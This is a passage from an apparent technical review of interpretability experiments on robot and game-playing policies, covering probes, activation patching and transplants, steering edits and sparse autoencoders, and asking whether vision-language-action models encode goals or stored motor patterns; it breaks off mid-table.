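Among moves that looked wrong on the decoded map, between 61 and 87 per cent were right in the real maze, depending on the maze's size. The model's moves were optimal about 87 per cent of the time in the real maze and about 83 per cent of the time on the decoded map. The model evidently had better information than the probe recovered, so the probe introduced some of the errors on the map.

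The probe worked on unseen mazes, but they were of the same kind and format as the mazes used to fit it. It would be useful to test the probe on mazes with a different goal symbol or an added distracting object. In other trials, the model picked up a useless key 17 per cent of the time. A probe fitted on goal squares could show whether the model represents the key's square as a goal.

To test whether the model uses the map, Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from a maze where the agent or the goal had moved. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probe had found the map, while copying all layers at once always changed it. But copying every layer at the words that describe the maze is much like showing the model the other maze, so it confirms only that the maze affects the move. The single-layer tests covered only three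 layers, and the information that guides the move may be spread across several.

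## Transplanting internal activity from one task to another

A probe can show what information a policy's activations contain, but testing how they affect behaviour requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another and check whether the behaviour changes to match the run they came from. In the maze experiment with GPT-OSS-20B, each copy could affect only one move. A robot arm makes hundreds of small movements in a task, so researchers have extended the method to whole episodes.

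### From one prediction to a whole episode

Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, set out the basic measurement. They run a policy once with the normal instruction and once with a corrupted one. Then they repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activations of one layer, ℓ, with those from the normal run. If *M* is a score of the output, such as its distance from the demonstrated movement, the layer's effect is

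effect(ℓ) = *M*(corrupted run with layer ℓ replaced) − *M*(corrupted run).

A large effect means that the layer holds information that matters for the movement. Measuring the effects takes a separate run for each layer, so many researchers instead estimate them all from gradients. These estimates can be badly wrong, although they had a correlation of 0.95 with the true effects in GR00T-N1.7. In π0.5, the correlation was only 0.09.

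To patch a whole episode, the researcher records the activations of chosen layers at every step while the policy carries out task A. The policy then starts task B, with B's scene and instruction, and at every step the researcher replaces the same layers' activations with those recorded during A.

Suppose task A is to fetch the soup, and someone moves the soup before task B begins. If the transplanted activity encodes the goal, the arm should go to the soup's new location. If it encodes a motor pattern, the arm should repeat its path from task A.

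### Overriding one task with another

Grant and colleagues tried this on five VLAs. In π0.5, they overwrote the last two of the action expert's 18 layers, at the positions for all 50 upcoming movements. They measured the result by comparing each action during the transplant, *a*ₜ, with the action at the same step in an ordinary run of A and in an ordinary run of B:

Δₜ = cos(*a*ₜ, *a*ₜᴬ) − cos(*a*ₜ, *a*ₜᴮ).

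The cosine is 1 when two actions point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so a positive Δₜ means that the action was more like A's. The *override rate* is

Pr(Δₜ > 0.05, given that |Δₜ| > 0.05).

The condition excludes near-ties, and this can change the override rate a lot. If six steps out of ten are near-ties and the other four favour A, the override rate is 100 per cent. The last column of the table includes near-ties, counting every step where Δₜ was above zero.

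| Policy | Episodes | Task B completed | Override rate | With near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (from hand velocity) |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |

Only π0.5 has a high rate that doesn't depend on the near-ties. In X-VLA, 60 per cent of the steps were near-ties. The two figures for GR00T N1.5, an earlier version of GR00T-N1.7, also use different measures, since the second compares the hand's velocity instead of the commanded action.

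Grant and colleagues suggest that transplants have less effect in SmolVLA because its action expert alternates between reading from the vision-language part and processing its own activity. Its low rate has two simpler explanations. First, the 52.1 per cent is an average of transplants into the action expert (78.6 per cent) and into the vision-language part (25.6 per cent), and the action expert's figure is the fairer comparison with π0.5. Second, the intervention was weaker. Each layer of these networks adds its results to a running total and passes the total on. The team replaced this total in the other VLAs, but in SmolVLA they could replace only what one component of each layer added, so the rest of the live activity still passed through.

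Disturbance alone does not explain the effect in π0.5. When the team inserted random activity of the same magnitude in 200 episodes, the policy's actions were closer to task A's than to task B's in 45.5 per cent of them, which is about chance. The policy often failed at task B, but it didn't perform task A instead.

Shuffling the steps in A's recording lowered the override rate only from 100 to 87 per cent in one version of π0.5, and to between 70 and 83 per cent in three others. A shuffled recording can't retrace A's path, so a high override rate shows a general pull towards A's actions but not necessarily a replay. By a stricter measure, which compares the shapes of whole paths, the arm's path was closer to A's in 91 per cent of 270 LIBERO-Goal episodes and 86 per cent of 44 LIBERO-Spatial episodes.

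A larger problem is that 1,614 of the π0.5 episodes came from LIBERO-Goal, where all ten tasks share one scene. Task A's object was therefore in the same place as during the recording. The arm would have gone there whether the transplanted activity encoded a goal or a motor pattern, so most of the evidence behind the 99.6 per cent figure is consistent with either.

### The object that moved

The test on a physical arm does separate the two predictions. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks and transplanted activity between two of them: putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. With the block activity, the arm stacked the blocks in all 26 trials, even though the instruction was about the toy. With the toy activity, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 trials, and in the other eight it reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The arm performed the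 other task in none of 49 trials without a transplant and in one of 48 trials with random activity.

The team then moved task A's object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and closed its gripper on empty space. When two blocks were swapped, the arm stacked them neatly but in the wrong order. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activations hold a "coordinate-bound motor program".

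### Why the arm had to go there

However, overwriting the last layers at every step also prevents new camera images from affecting the movement. The vision-language part still processes these images, but nothing it computes can reach the output.

The mathematics of flow matching makes this exact. π0.5 starts from random numbers ε and adds a series of small steps, each of size δ in a direction *v*ₖ that the network predicts. In the recorded run, the resulting action was

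*a*ᴬ = εᴬ + Σₖ δ*v*ₖᴬ.

During the transplant, the last layer always holds A's activations, so the predicted directions are A's too, whatever the camera sees. Only the starting noise can differ:

*a* = εᴮ + Σₖ δ*v*ₖᴬ = *a*ᴬ + (εᴮ − εᴬ).

With the same starting noise, the policy must output A's recorded action. Grant and colleagues give this formula and confirmed in simulation that reusing the noise reproduced the recorded action exactly. They reused the noise on the physical arm because mismatched noise had weakened the override and disturbed the gripper. They did not control for this mismatch in their simulated episodes.

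Suppose we record the mug seeker from the earlier example as it reaches for a mug at 30 cm, starting from a noise value of −2. Its steps add up to 32. We then move the mug to 45 cm and overwrite the last layer with the recording. The output is −2 + 32 = 30, so the hand misses the mug by 15 cm. A policy that seeks the mug perfectly would therefore also go to the recorded place in 50 of 50 trials.

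The physical test confirms that the last layers encode a movement, but this must be true of any policy, because only the movement command comes after those layers. The test doesn't show whether the earlier layers computed that movement from a goal. The control without a transplant is more informative, because the same policy, given task A's instruction, reached for the displaced object.

Weakening the transplant does not by itself solve the problem. When the team blended live and recorded activations in equal parts, the actions followed A in 34 of 35 episodes. Some live vision could still influence the movement, but the episodes took place in LIBERO-Goal's shared scene, where A's object had not moved.

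The experiments don't establish that the code uses absolute coordinates, either. In the simulated tasks, π0.5's commands are small displacements of the hand, so the same commands from a different starting posture would move the hand to a different place. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that the code might instead use positions relative to the scene. Shifting the entire simulated world would distinguish between the two, but they did not try it.

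### Which part selects the task

Grant and colleagues also argue that the vision-language part selects the goal and the action expert holds the coordinates. In SmolVLA, transplants into the action expert usually sent the arm to the wrong place, while transplants into the vision-language part tended to make the arm stall. This fits the proposed division, but a stalled arm shows only that the transplant disrupted something.

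The evidence from probes is modest. In π0.5, a classifier identified the task with 76.4 per cent accuracy from the best layer of the vision-language part and 62.6 per cent from the last layer of the action expert. The team reports this as a gap of 14 points, but the gap is 10 points between the best layers of each part and 6 between the last layers. Much of the information about the task seems to be available in both parts. For GR00T N1.5, the main evidence is that switching off layers of the action expert does more damage than switching off some of the layers that prepare its input, which again shows only that the policy depends on the action expert's layers.

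A better experiment edited activity in the vision-language part and kept the live camera input. The team replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, so the input no longer specified which of several possible tasks to do. They then edited one layer to restore the activity that the true instruction would have produced there. For π0.5 and SmolVLA, they copied in the average activations at the instruction's words. For the other policies, they added the average difference in activations between the true instruction and the filler. The table shows how often each policy completed the chosen task.

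| Condition | π0.5 | SmolVLA | X-VLA | GR00T N1.5 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 | 46 of 50 | 86 of 90 | 91 of 100 | 30 of 30 |
| Filler | 12 of 150 | 0 of 50 | 2 of 90 | 3 of 100 | 6 of 30 |
| Filler, edited for the chosen task | 137 of 150 | 44 of 50 | 50 of 90 | 93 of 100 | 8 of 30 |
| Filler, edited for another task | 2 of 150 | 1 of 150 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 30 |

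In four of the five policies, activity in the vision-language part is therefore enough to select a task. The exception, OpenVLA-OFT, has no separate action expert. In π0.5, edits worked at layers 2 and 5, but an earlier attempt at layers 9 and 13 failed, so the policy seems to process the instruction in its early layers.

A policy can select a task without representing its outcome. The edits came from runs in the same scene, with the objects in their usual places, so an internal label that merely picks one of ten stored paths would produce the same results. The team also did not test whether an edit could override a real instruction for a different task.

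### Whatever stands in the familiar place

Chen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about π0.5. Of the 381 altered trials their annotator labelled, 264 showed familiar behaviour: the original task in 200, another demonstrated task in 59 and a mixture of tasks in 5. The familiar behaviour could succeed under two of the changes, a small shift of the target and a rewording of its location. Excluding trials with those two changes raises the share of familiar behaviour from 69 to 87 per cent.

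The team checked the annotator's labels against the recorded motion. For 99 LIBERO-Goal trials labelled as familiar, they calculated which demonstration the motion most resembled. In 87 of them, the closest demonstration came from the task the annotator had named. GR00T-N1.7 behaved similarly, and 73 per cent of its behaviour was familiar, although its behaviour was unrecognisable more often than π0.5's.

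Familiar behaviour could still be a replay of fixed coordinates, so the team combined two changes while keeping the instruction the same. They swapped the named object with another one, then moved that other object 10 cm from the familiar place.

| What the policy encodes | Where the gripper should go |
|---|---|
| Absolute coordinates | The familiar place, missing the shifted object by 10 cm |
| Whatever stands near the familiar place | The shifted object, though it is the wrong one |
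| The named object | The named object in its new place |

In all nine trials, π0.5 went to the shifted object and picked it up. The policy had chosen its target by location and then followed that object by sight. The trials were few and covered only one distance, but the results are hard to reconcile with a replay of fixed coordinates.

### Replacing what the action expert reads

Chen and colleagues also transplanted activity at an earlier point in the network. As the vision-language part processes the images and the instruction, it stores its results in a *cache*, which the action expert reads while it generates a movement. According to Wulff and Cangelosi, π0.5's action expert shares its layers with the vision-language part and reads from it through attention. GR00T-N1.7 instead has layers dedicated to reading from the vision-language part.

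At every step, the team replaced the whole cache with one computed from another task's instruction and first camera image. They ran four trials on each of the 50 pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks in which the other task's object was also in the current scene.

| Result | π0.5 | GR00T-N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm ended nearer the other task's object | 109 of 200 | 121 of 200 |
| The same, with the original cache | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
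| Completed the original task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Completed the other task | 0 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

GR00T-N1.7 has no such cache, so the team replaced the features that its action expert reads. The replacement redirected both policies, which is better evidence than a stall. But it again removed live vision, because the cache contained an old image of a different scene. That image could have given the action expert the old position of the other task's object, but not its current one, which may be why no trial succeeded.

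The results for individual pairs support this reading. In π0.5, all four trials ended nearer the other object in 25 pairs, and none did in 21. The 50 pairs use the same combinations of scene and object as Jiang and colleagues. In 20 of them, the two objects share a training location. If the cache sends the arm to the other object's training location, the arm reaches the original object in those 20 pairs and the trial counts as a failure. The other 30 pairs provide 120 trials, close to the 109 and 121 successes that Chen and colleagues counted. This can't be the whole explanation, because the replacement failed in every trial for both policies in only 14 pairs. Nobody has checked where the arm went in each pair.

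### Coordinates or familiar places

The two teams' conclusions seem to conflict, but their experiments mostly tested different things.

| Experiment on π0.5 | What the researchers replaced | Could live vision guide the arm? | Where the arm went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, with transplant | Last two layers of the action expert | No | The recorded place |
| Grant, without transplant | Nothing | Yes | The moved object |
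| Chen, swap and shift | Nothing | Yes | The object near the familiar place |
| Chen, new cache | Everything read from the vision-language part | No | Often towards the other task's object |

The teams' results agree for the unmodified policy, because π0.5 followed an object that had moved by 10 to 15 cm. The arm went to fixed coordinates only when a transplant had cut off its camera input. "Whatever stands near the familiar place" therefore describes the unmodified policy's target better than "absolute coordinates", at least for picking things up over short distances.

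This may not hold for putting things down. In the example of the can on the floor, the basket had moved, not the can. A policy could follow an object by sight while reaching for it and still release it at a stored position. Neither team ran a transplant in which the destination had moved.

### A patch that leaves vision live

A fair transplant must let the policy combine the transplanted activity with the current scene. Researchers can do this by patching only the activations at the instruction's words, in an early layer of the vision-language part, while the policy keeps processing new images.

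Chen and colleagues ran a similar but smaller experiment on 45 LIBERO-Goal trials in which an altered instruction had made π0.5 perform the wrong task. For each trial, they kept the current image and replaced the final layer of the cache with one computed from that image and another task's instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards the demonstrated movement for that task, with an average cosine of 0.44, compared with 0.18 for the other tasks. But they tested one prediction at a time, with the objects in their usual places.

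A transplant can distinguish a goal from a motor pattern only if task A's object is in one location during training, another during the recording, and a third during the transplant. The policy must also be able to reach the object at the second and third locations without a transplant. The researcher then patches one layer at a time and notes where the arm goes.

- If it goes to the object's current location, the patched activity specifies the object, and later layers find it in the scene.
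- If it goes to the location in the recording, the patched activity already contains a position. Earlier patching experiments on VLAs suggest that this happens in the later layers of the vision-language part.
- If it goes to the training location, the activity selects a stored place, as a motor pattern would.

Replacing every layer of the cache with one computed from the current image and A's instruction is equivalent to giving the policy A's instruction, so it would add nothing.

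In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) took existing recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey reaching in one of seven directions, and used a separate network to turn a short stretch of each recording into a signal for a simulated robot arm. Three coloured cubes stood in three of the seven directions. The arm's policy had been trained on each layout with each cube as the target, so it could not tell from the image which cube to pick up. It received the transplanted signal once, at the start, then relied on new camera images and the position of the arm's joints.

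With the right signal, the arm approached the intended cube in all 30 scenes and lifted it in 27. The team then kept each scene the same but replaced the signal with one from a reach in another direction. The new signal pointed at an empty spot in 14 scenes and at another cube in the other 16. In those 16, the arm picked up the other cube 13 times and lifted nothing three times. It never grasped the original target.

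With the substituted signal, the policy still computed its own approach and grasp, unlike with the overwritten layers in π0.5. The result meets the redirection condition for a direction but not for an object, because the signal contained nothing about a cube's colour or identity. If someone had moved the intended cube to another of the seven directions after the signal was read, the policy could not have identified which cube to follow.

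## Editing one variable or blocking one pathway

Overwriting whole layers stops a policy from using the camera image. If an experimenter instead changes only the activations that encode a target's location, the rest of the network still responds to the present scene and must compute the movements needed to reach the new location.

### One activation in a maze

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues made an early edit of this kind in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They studied a small network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with rewards, as they had trained the CoinRun agents. The network steers a mouse from the bottom left of a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right.

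When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues collected 5,239 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split, and the mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them. They could predict which way it would go with 82 per cent accuracy from the distance between the cheese and the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was nearby. They conclude that the network has several goals and that the maze determines which one it pursues. They also suggest that seeing cheese close by draws the mouse, since straight-line distance shouldn't matter to an animal that has to walk around walls. The evidence for this is weak, because leaving that distance out lowered the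 accuracy by less than one percentage point.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each a rough map of the maze. The team found 11 grids that were most active where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in these grids with those from another maze and checked the mouse's most probable move at the fork. The move changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

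They then changed a single activation out of 32,768, setting one point in one grid to a high value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, the team removed the cheese, aimed the edit at every square in turn and calculated

*P* = (π(*a*₁) × π(*a*₂) × … × π(*a*ₜ))^(1/*t*),

where π(*a*ᵢ) is the probability of taking the *i*th step of the direct route to the chosen square. *P* averaged 0.647 in mazes of 13 by 13 squares, and 0.695 when the team edited all 11 grids. These are probabilities per step, not success rates. At exactly 0.647 per step, the mouse would complete a ten-step route without a single wrong move only 1.3 per cent of the time, though it might still arrive after a detour.

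The edit worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner, and less well the farther a square was from that route. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team did not find.

In another edit, the team recorded the network's activity with and without the cheese and subtracted the difference while the mouse was running. The mouse then became much less likely to go for the cheese and usually behaved as if it were hidden. The same difference worked in another maze only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, so the edit seems to have removed information about the cheese's location rather than a general attraction to cheese. A similar edit made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, and the team could combine the two. An experimenter can therefore adjust at least two of the network's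 targets separately and redirect it to places where it never found cheese in training.

### A longer route in Sokoban

Edits can also change an agent's route without changing its destination. In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned the game from rewards. Unlike PlaNet, this agent had no separate component for predicting the effects of its actions.

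The team fitted linear probes to the activations at each square of the board. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and another the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either could also answer "never". Together, the answers for all the squares form a decoded plan. Each possible answer *k* has its own vector *w*ₖ in the probe, so the team could edit the plan at one square by adding that vector to the activations *g* there:

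*g*′ = *g* + *w*ₖ.

They built levels with a short and a long solution, and the agent normally chose the short one. They added the vector for "never" along the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each type, with random vectors of similar size for comparison.

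| Layer edited | Agent's route | With random vectors | Box's route | With random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The results for random vectors varied widely between sets, so a few successful edits would have been weak evidence. The trained vectors did much better on average in every layer, although the margin for boxes was modest in the first layer.

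The edits covered only the short route and one square of the long one. The agent worked out the rest of the long route and still got the boxes onto their targets. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan also changed at squares they had not edited. This is good evidence that the agent plans, and that it can reach the same result by different movements. It doesn't test whether an edit can give the agent a different goal, because the task was to put the boxes on the targets with or without the edits.

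A decoded plan does not always control behaviour. *Says Left, Reaches Right* (2026) reports that edits to the plan decoded from a two-armed VLA redirected no reaches on their own. When the researchers forced the policy to select its other arm, that arm stayed idle in 17 of 18 valid outputs.

### A false wrist angle

*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* distinguishes two kinds of edit. A *belief edit* changes a policy's internal estimate of the situation, such as the angle of its wrist. An *action edit* changes the command it is about to give.

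The team tried a belief edit on MolmoBot by writing a false wrist angle into its action expert. The activations trace a curve as the wrist turns, so adding the same vector at every angle would not work. The team trained a small network to map the curve onto a circle, moved the current point around the circle by 20 or 40 degrees, and added the resulting difference to the activations. MolmoBot turned its wrist in the opposite direction to the edit, by 0.33 degrees per degree of the edit after a single edit and by 1.0 to 1.3 degrees when the team kept the edit in place.

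A simple model accounts for most of this. Let θ be the real angle, θ* the angle the policy is steering towards and *e* the false rotation. Suppose that each command closes a third of the apparent gap:

change in θ = (θ* − (θ + *e*))/3.

If the wrist is already at θ* and *e* is 30 degrees, the first command turns it by −10 degrees. The apparent error is now 20 degrees, so the next command turns it by −6.7 degrees, and continuing this way, the turns add up to −30 degrees. The model therefore predicts a final rotation of 1.0 times the false angle, but it doesn't explain why the wrist sometimes turned further.

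To make an action edit, the team worked backwards from MolmoBot's output to find a change in the activations that would reverse the gripper command without moving the arm. Adding this change opened or closed the gripper directly. This result is less informative than the wrist result, because the team chose the gripper edit for its effect on the output, while nothing in the method for the wrist determined which way it would turn.

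The wrist's response shows that MolmoBot was steering towards some angle, which a policy that only replayed stored turns would not do. But the angle might itself be stored, like the setting on a thermostat. The three invented policies from the mug example show which edits would reveal whether it is. The table gives the change in the hand's final position.

| False information | Joint replayer | Coordinate seeker | Mug seeker |
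|---|---|---|---|
| The hand is 5 cm further right than it really is | None | 5 cm left | 5 cm left |
| The mug is 5 cm further right than it really is | None | None | 5 cm right |

A policy that compensates for a false hand position is not the joint replayer, but only a false target position can show which of the two seekers it is. The single-activation edit in the maze supplied a false target position.

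### A push in mid-movement

Pushing a limb, like a belief edit, creates a gap between where the body seems to be and where it should be, and a stored setting can be enough to close it. Polit and Bizzi (1979), in *Characteristics of Motor Programs Underlying Arm Movements in Monkeys*, trained monkeys to point at a target with the forearm and then cut the sensory nerves from the arm. The monkeys could neither see nor feel the arm, yet they pointed accurately even when the experimenters displaced it just before the movement. One explanation is that muscles behave like springs, so the brain only has to set the angle at which they balance. When the experimenters changed the arm's position relative to the body, the stored angle no longer pointed at the target and these monkeys missed, while monkeys with intact nerves soon adjusted.

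Human speech provides better evidence for a goal. In *Functionally Specific Articulatory Cooperation Following Jaw Perturbations During Speech*, Kelso, Tuller and colleagues (1984) unexpectedly pulled down on people's jaws as they finished saying "bab" or "baz". A *b* requires closed lips, and during "bab" both lips moved further to close the gap. A *z* requires the tongue to be near the roof of the mouth, and during "baz" the tongue muscles became more active, while the lips did not actively compensate. The pull was the same, but the correction depended on the sound and involved parts of the mouth other than the jaw. A stored jaw angle can't explain this, although a stored setting for the gap between the lips might.

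Another way to tell a goal from a stored setting is to let several endpoints count as success. In *Influence of the Behavioral Goal and Environmental Obstacles on Rapid Feedback Responses*, Nashed, Crevecoeur and Scott (2012) had people reach for either a small dot or a long bar, and sometimes pushed the hand sideways on the way. People aiming for the dot steered back to it, while those aiming for the bar often went on to a different point along it, which still counted as reaching the target. The difference appeared in muscle activity within as little as 70 milliseconds of the push.

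The same test could apply to a robot carrying a can to a wide basket. If someone pushes the arm sideways and the robot drops the can at a new point inside the basket, it is probably not steering to a fixed release point. If the robot returns to the usual point, the result is ambiguous, because the demonstrators may always have aimed for the middle.

### Features that change the manner of a movement

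Some of the first edits to VLAs changed how the robot moved rather than what it was trying to reach. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) found vectors inside OpenVLA that favoured words such as "fast" or "slow", and fixed how strongly each contributed. In simulation, the robot's hand moved about 28 per cent farther with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. The words' meanings had evidently survived the robot training and could influence movement.

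A *sparse autoencoder* is a way to find variables that nobody has named beforehand. It is a network that learns to describe activations *h* as a sum of a few active features out of many:

*h* ≈ *b* + Σᵢ *z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *b* is a constant, *d*ᵢ is the direction of feature *i* and *z*ᵢ is its current strength. To edit one feature, the researcher adds (α − 1)*z*ᵢ*d*ᵢ to the activations. Setting α to 0 removes the feature, and setting it to 2 doubles it.

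Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, tested such edits on OpenVLA and π0.5. In π0.5's vision-language part, removing any one of the selected features hardly affected success. In its action expert, removing one of the highest-ranked features usually cut success from 96 per cent to almost zero, whichever task the robot was doing. Neither result identifies a goal. A gentler edit revealed more. Strengthening one feature by 50 per cent made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and it still completed the task in all 30 trials. The team had drawn this feature from a random sample, so they did not need their ranking to find it.

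Sparse autoencoders have a further problem when an object is always in the same place. Suppose a policy represents "soup" by adding a vector *u* to its activations and "left side of the table" by adding a vector *v*. If the soup is on the left in every recording, and nothing else ever is, the activations contain both vectors or neither. An autoencoder trained to keep few features active will then learn *u* + *v* as one feature. A researcher might label it "soup", strengthen it and see the arm go to the soup, but the arm would also go there if only *v* mattered. Recordings with the soup in other places would help, provided the policy keeps the two vectors separate.

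The team avoided this confound in a test on a real robot, which had to approach either red or yellow chips whose positions varied. Suppressing some features kept the arm farther from the requested colour, but the team could not reliably make it approach the other colour.

### Crossing the object with its place

Copying activations at individual words can separate an object's identity from its location, provided the recordings vary the two independently. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* uses this method on three VLAs: π0.5, MolmoBot and MolmoAct2. Suppose a robot has to pick up an apple on the left, with a banana on the right. The researchers copy activations into this run from another run, which can differ in the requested object, the arrangement or both.

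| Run that supplies the activations | Arm's direction if they encode the object | Arm's direction if they encode the place |
|---|---|---|
| Banana requested, same arrangement | Right | Right |
| Apple requested, fruits swapped | Left | Right |
| Banana requested, fruits swapped | Right | Left |

The first row cannot separate the two codes, but the others can. The team measured the effect on the predicted path, τ, as a fraction of the change that a new instruction would cause:

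*E* = ⟨τ_patched − τ_original, τ_new − τ_original⟩ / ‖τ_new − τ_original‖².

A value of 0 means no shift towards the other object, and 1 means a complete shift. This measure is the basis for the finding that the object's name determines the target in earlier layers, while later layers encode the object's location. The location was encoded at later words and, in π0.5, also in the image activations. Editing the name can therefore redirect the arm to the object wherever it now is, while an edit in the later layers may only send the arm to a particular location.

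To find where the action expert gets this information, the team also replaced what the expert reads from each layer. In π0.5, doing this for three neighbouring layers produced more than 70 per cent of the full shift. These measurements covered only the first prediction of each episode, but the team tested the conclusion over whole tasks by training a version of MolmoBot whose action expert could read from only three of the 36 layers. Over 3,000 trials, this version succeeded in 46.7 per cent and the original in 46.9 per cent. A version that read only from a layer outside the important band succeeded in 17.8 per cent, but it also had less training than the three-layer version.

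### Two routes from the instruction to the arm

After two objects trade places, π0.5 usually takes the instruction shortcut and reaches for the requested object's training location. This could mean that the policy can't find the object in the image, or that something overrides the information about where it is. Zhang and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by blocking connections inside the network.

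In π0.5, the instruction can affect the movement through two routes. In the *image route*, information from the instruction enters the activations for each part of the camera image, which the action expert then reads. In the *direct route*, the action expert reads the instruction's own activations. The team could block either route without changing the image, the instruction or the other route. As a check, they blocked the image route and changed the requested object's name, and the activations for that object's part of the image stayed exactly the same.

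| Route blocked | First grasps on the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| None | 29 |
| Image route | 0 |
| Direct route | 64 |
| Both | 4 |

π0.5 was therefore already using the image route to find moved objects, and the direct route was pulling the arm back to the training location. The last row confirms that the extra grasps after blocking the direct route depended on the image route. These counts are strict, because they leave out two of the five tasks, in which the moved object stood at another task's training location. Over all five tasks, blocking the direct route raised the number of successful trials from 15 to 81.

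With the direct route blocked, π0.5 still reached the right object in 199 of 200 trials in the original scenes. After a swap, however, blocking the route revealed a different, well-organised behaviour, much as silencing the caudate nucleus did in the overtrained rats. Tests on the original scenes alone would have suggested that the route did almost nothing.

The image route therefore carries at least a code for the named object. Testing whether it also carries a code for the outcome would require a case that separates the two, such as the can that is already in the basket.

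### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Zhang and colleagues turned the two blocks into a way to correct the policy while it runs. As π0.5 generates a movement, it repeatedly predicts a direction *v* in which to adjust it. The team computes this direction three times: normally, with part of the image route blocked, and with the direct route blocked. The contribution of each route is the difference that blocking it makes:

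*v*_image = *v* − *v*(image route blocked),

*v*_direct = *v* − *v*(direct route blocked).

The policy then follows

*v*_new = *v* + 5*v*_image − *v*_direct.

In the mug example, suppose the mug has moved from 30 to 45 cm and the starting noise is 0, so that the first predicted direction equals the predicted final position. If the policy predicts 32 normally, 30 with the image route blocked and 35 with the direct route blocked, the image route contributes 2 and the direct route contributes −3. The corrected prediction is 32 + 10 + 3 = 45. These numbers were chosen to work out exactly, and with others the formula could fall short or overshoot.

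The method needs no retraining and no information about where the object is. The table compares it with the unmodified policy.

| Test | π0.5 | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, success | 96.7% | 95.2% |
| LIBERO-Object after swaps, correct first grasp | 22.0% | 52.6% |
| LIBERO-Object after swaps, success | 16.6% | 40.8% |
| Target moved more than 30 cm, correct first grasp | 24% | 50% |
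| Target moved more than 30 cm, success | 6% | 13% |

The team chose the strength of the correction using some of the same starting positions as in the evaluation, which may have inflated the results slightly but is very unlikely to explain gains this large. The clearest case is the milk. After a swap, π0.5 grasped it first in none of 50 trials without guidance and in 46 with guidance. The policy evidently had the information and the skill to do this, even though its earlier failures had looked like proof that it could not find the milk.

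Strengthening the whole instruction does not have the same effect, because it also strengthens the shortcut. An earlier method that did this reduced correct first grasps of the moved soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the arm's first grasps were of the butter, which was now where the soup had been during training.

A policy can therefore contain both a representation of the target and a shortcut, because training on demonstrations that fit both does not penalize either. Tests of such a policy need to determine which of the two controls the arm in a given scene, and the answer can differ between objects. For example, guidance did not help with the barbecue sauce. When the instruction named the sauce, π0.5's attention showed little preference for it over other objects, so there was probably no useful signal to strengthen.

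The relative influence of the image and the instruction can also change from one layer to the next. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on two tasks, each always shown from its own camera viewpoint, then swapped the viewpoints. They blocked one source of information at a time in each layer and measured whether the activations for the upcoming movement became more like those for the instructed task or those for the task paired with that viewpoint in training. In the early layers, the image moved the activations towards the task paired with the viewpoint. In SmolVLA, the instruction moved them back towards the instructed task in later layers, and the arm never went for the wrong bowl. In the policies that relied more on the viewpoint, this correction was weak or even favoured the wrong task. Yet SmolVLA was still prone to another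 shortcut, as it mostly followed the scene when Zhang and colleagues requested a different object.

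## A complete test, worked through with numbers

The experiments described so far each test part of the question, mostly on different policies. This section takes one invented policy through the whole procedure. The results are also invented, but the statistical methods and the pitfalls come from published work.

### Rival codes and their predictions

The invented policy is a VLA that puts a lidded cup on either a tray or a cloth mat, whichever the instruction names. In all 400 demonstrations, the tray was centred 20 cm from the left end of the table and the mat 80 cm from it. The cup's starting position varied along the front edge. Half the demonstrations used a two-jaw gripper that holds the cup by its side, and half used a suction gripper that lifts it by the lid.

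Both tasks share one scene, so the policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart. Each name always went with the same place, so the policy could use the instruction in several ways. Before running any trials, the testers write down what each candidate code would make the arm do when the instruction names the tray. The tray and the mat are both 12 cm wide, so a cup released 10 cm from the tray's centre lands on the table.

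| What the policy encodes | Tray moved 10 cm | Tray moved 30 cm | Tray and mat swapped | Cup already on the tray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
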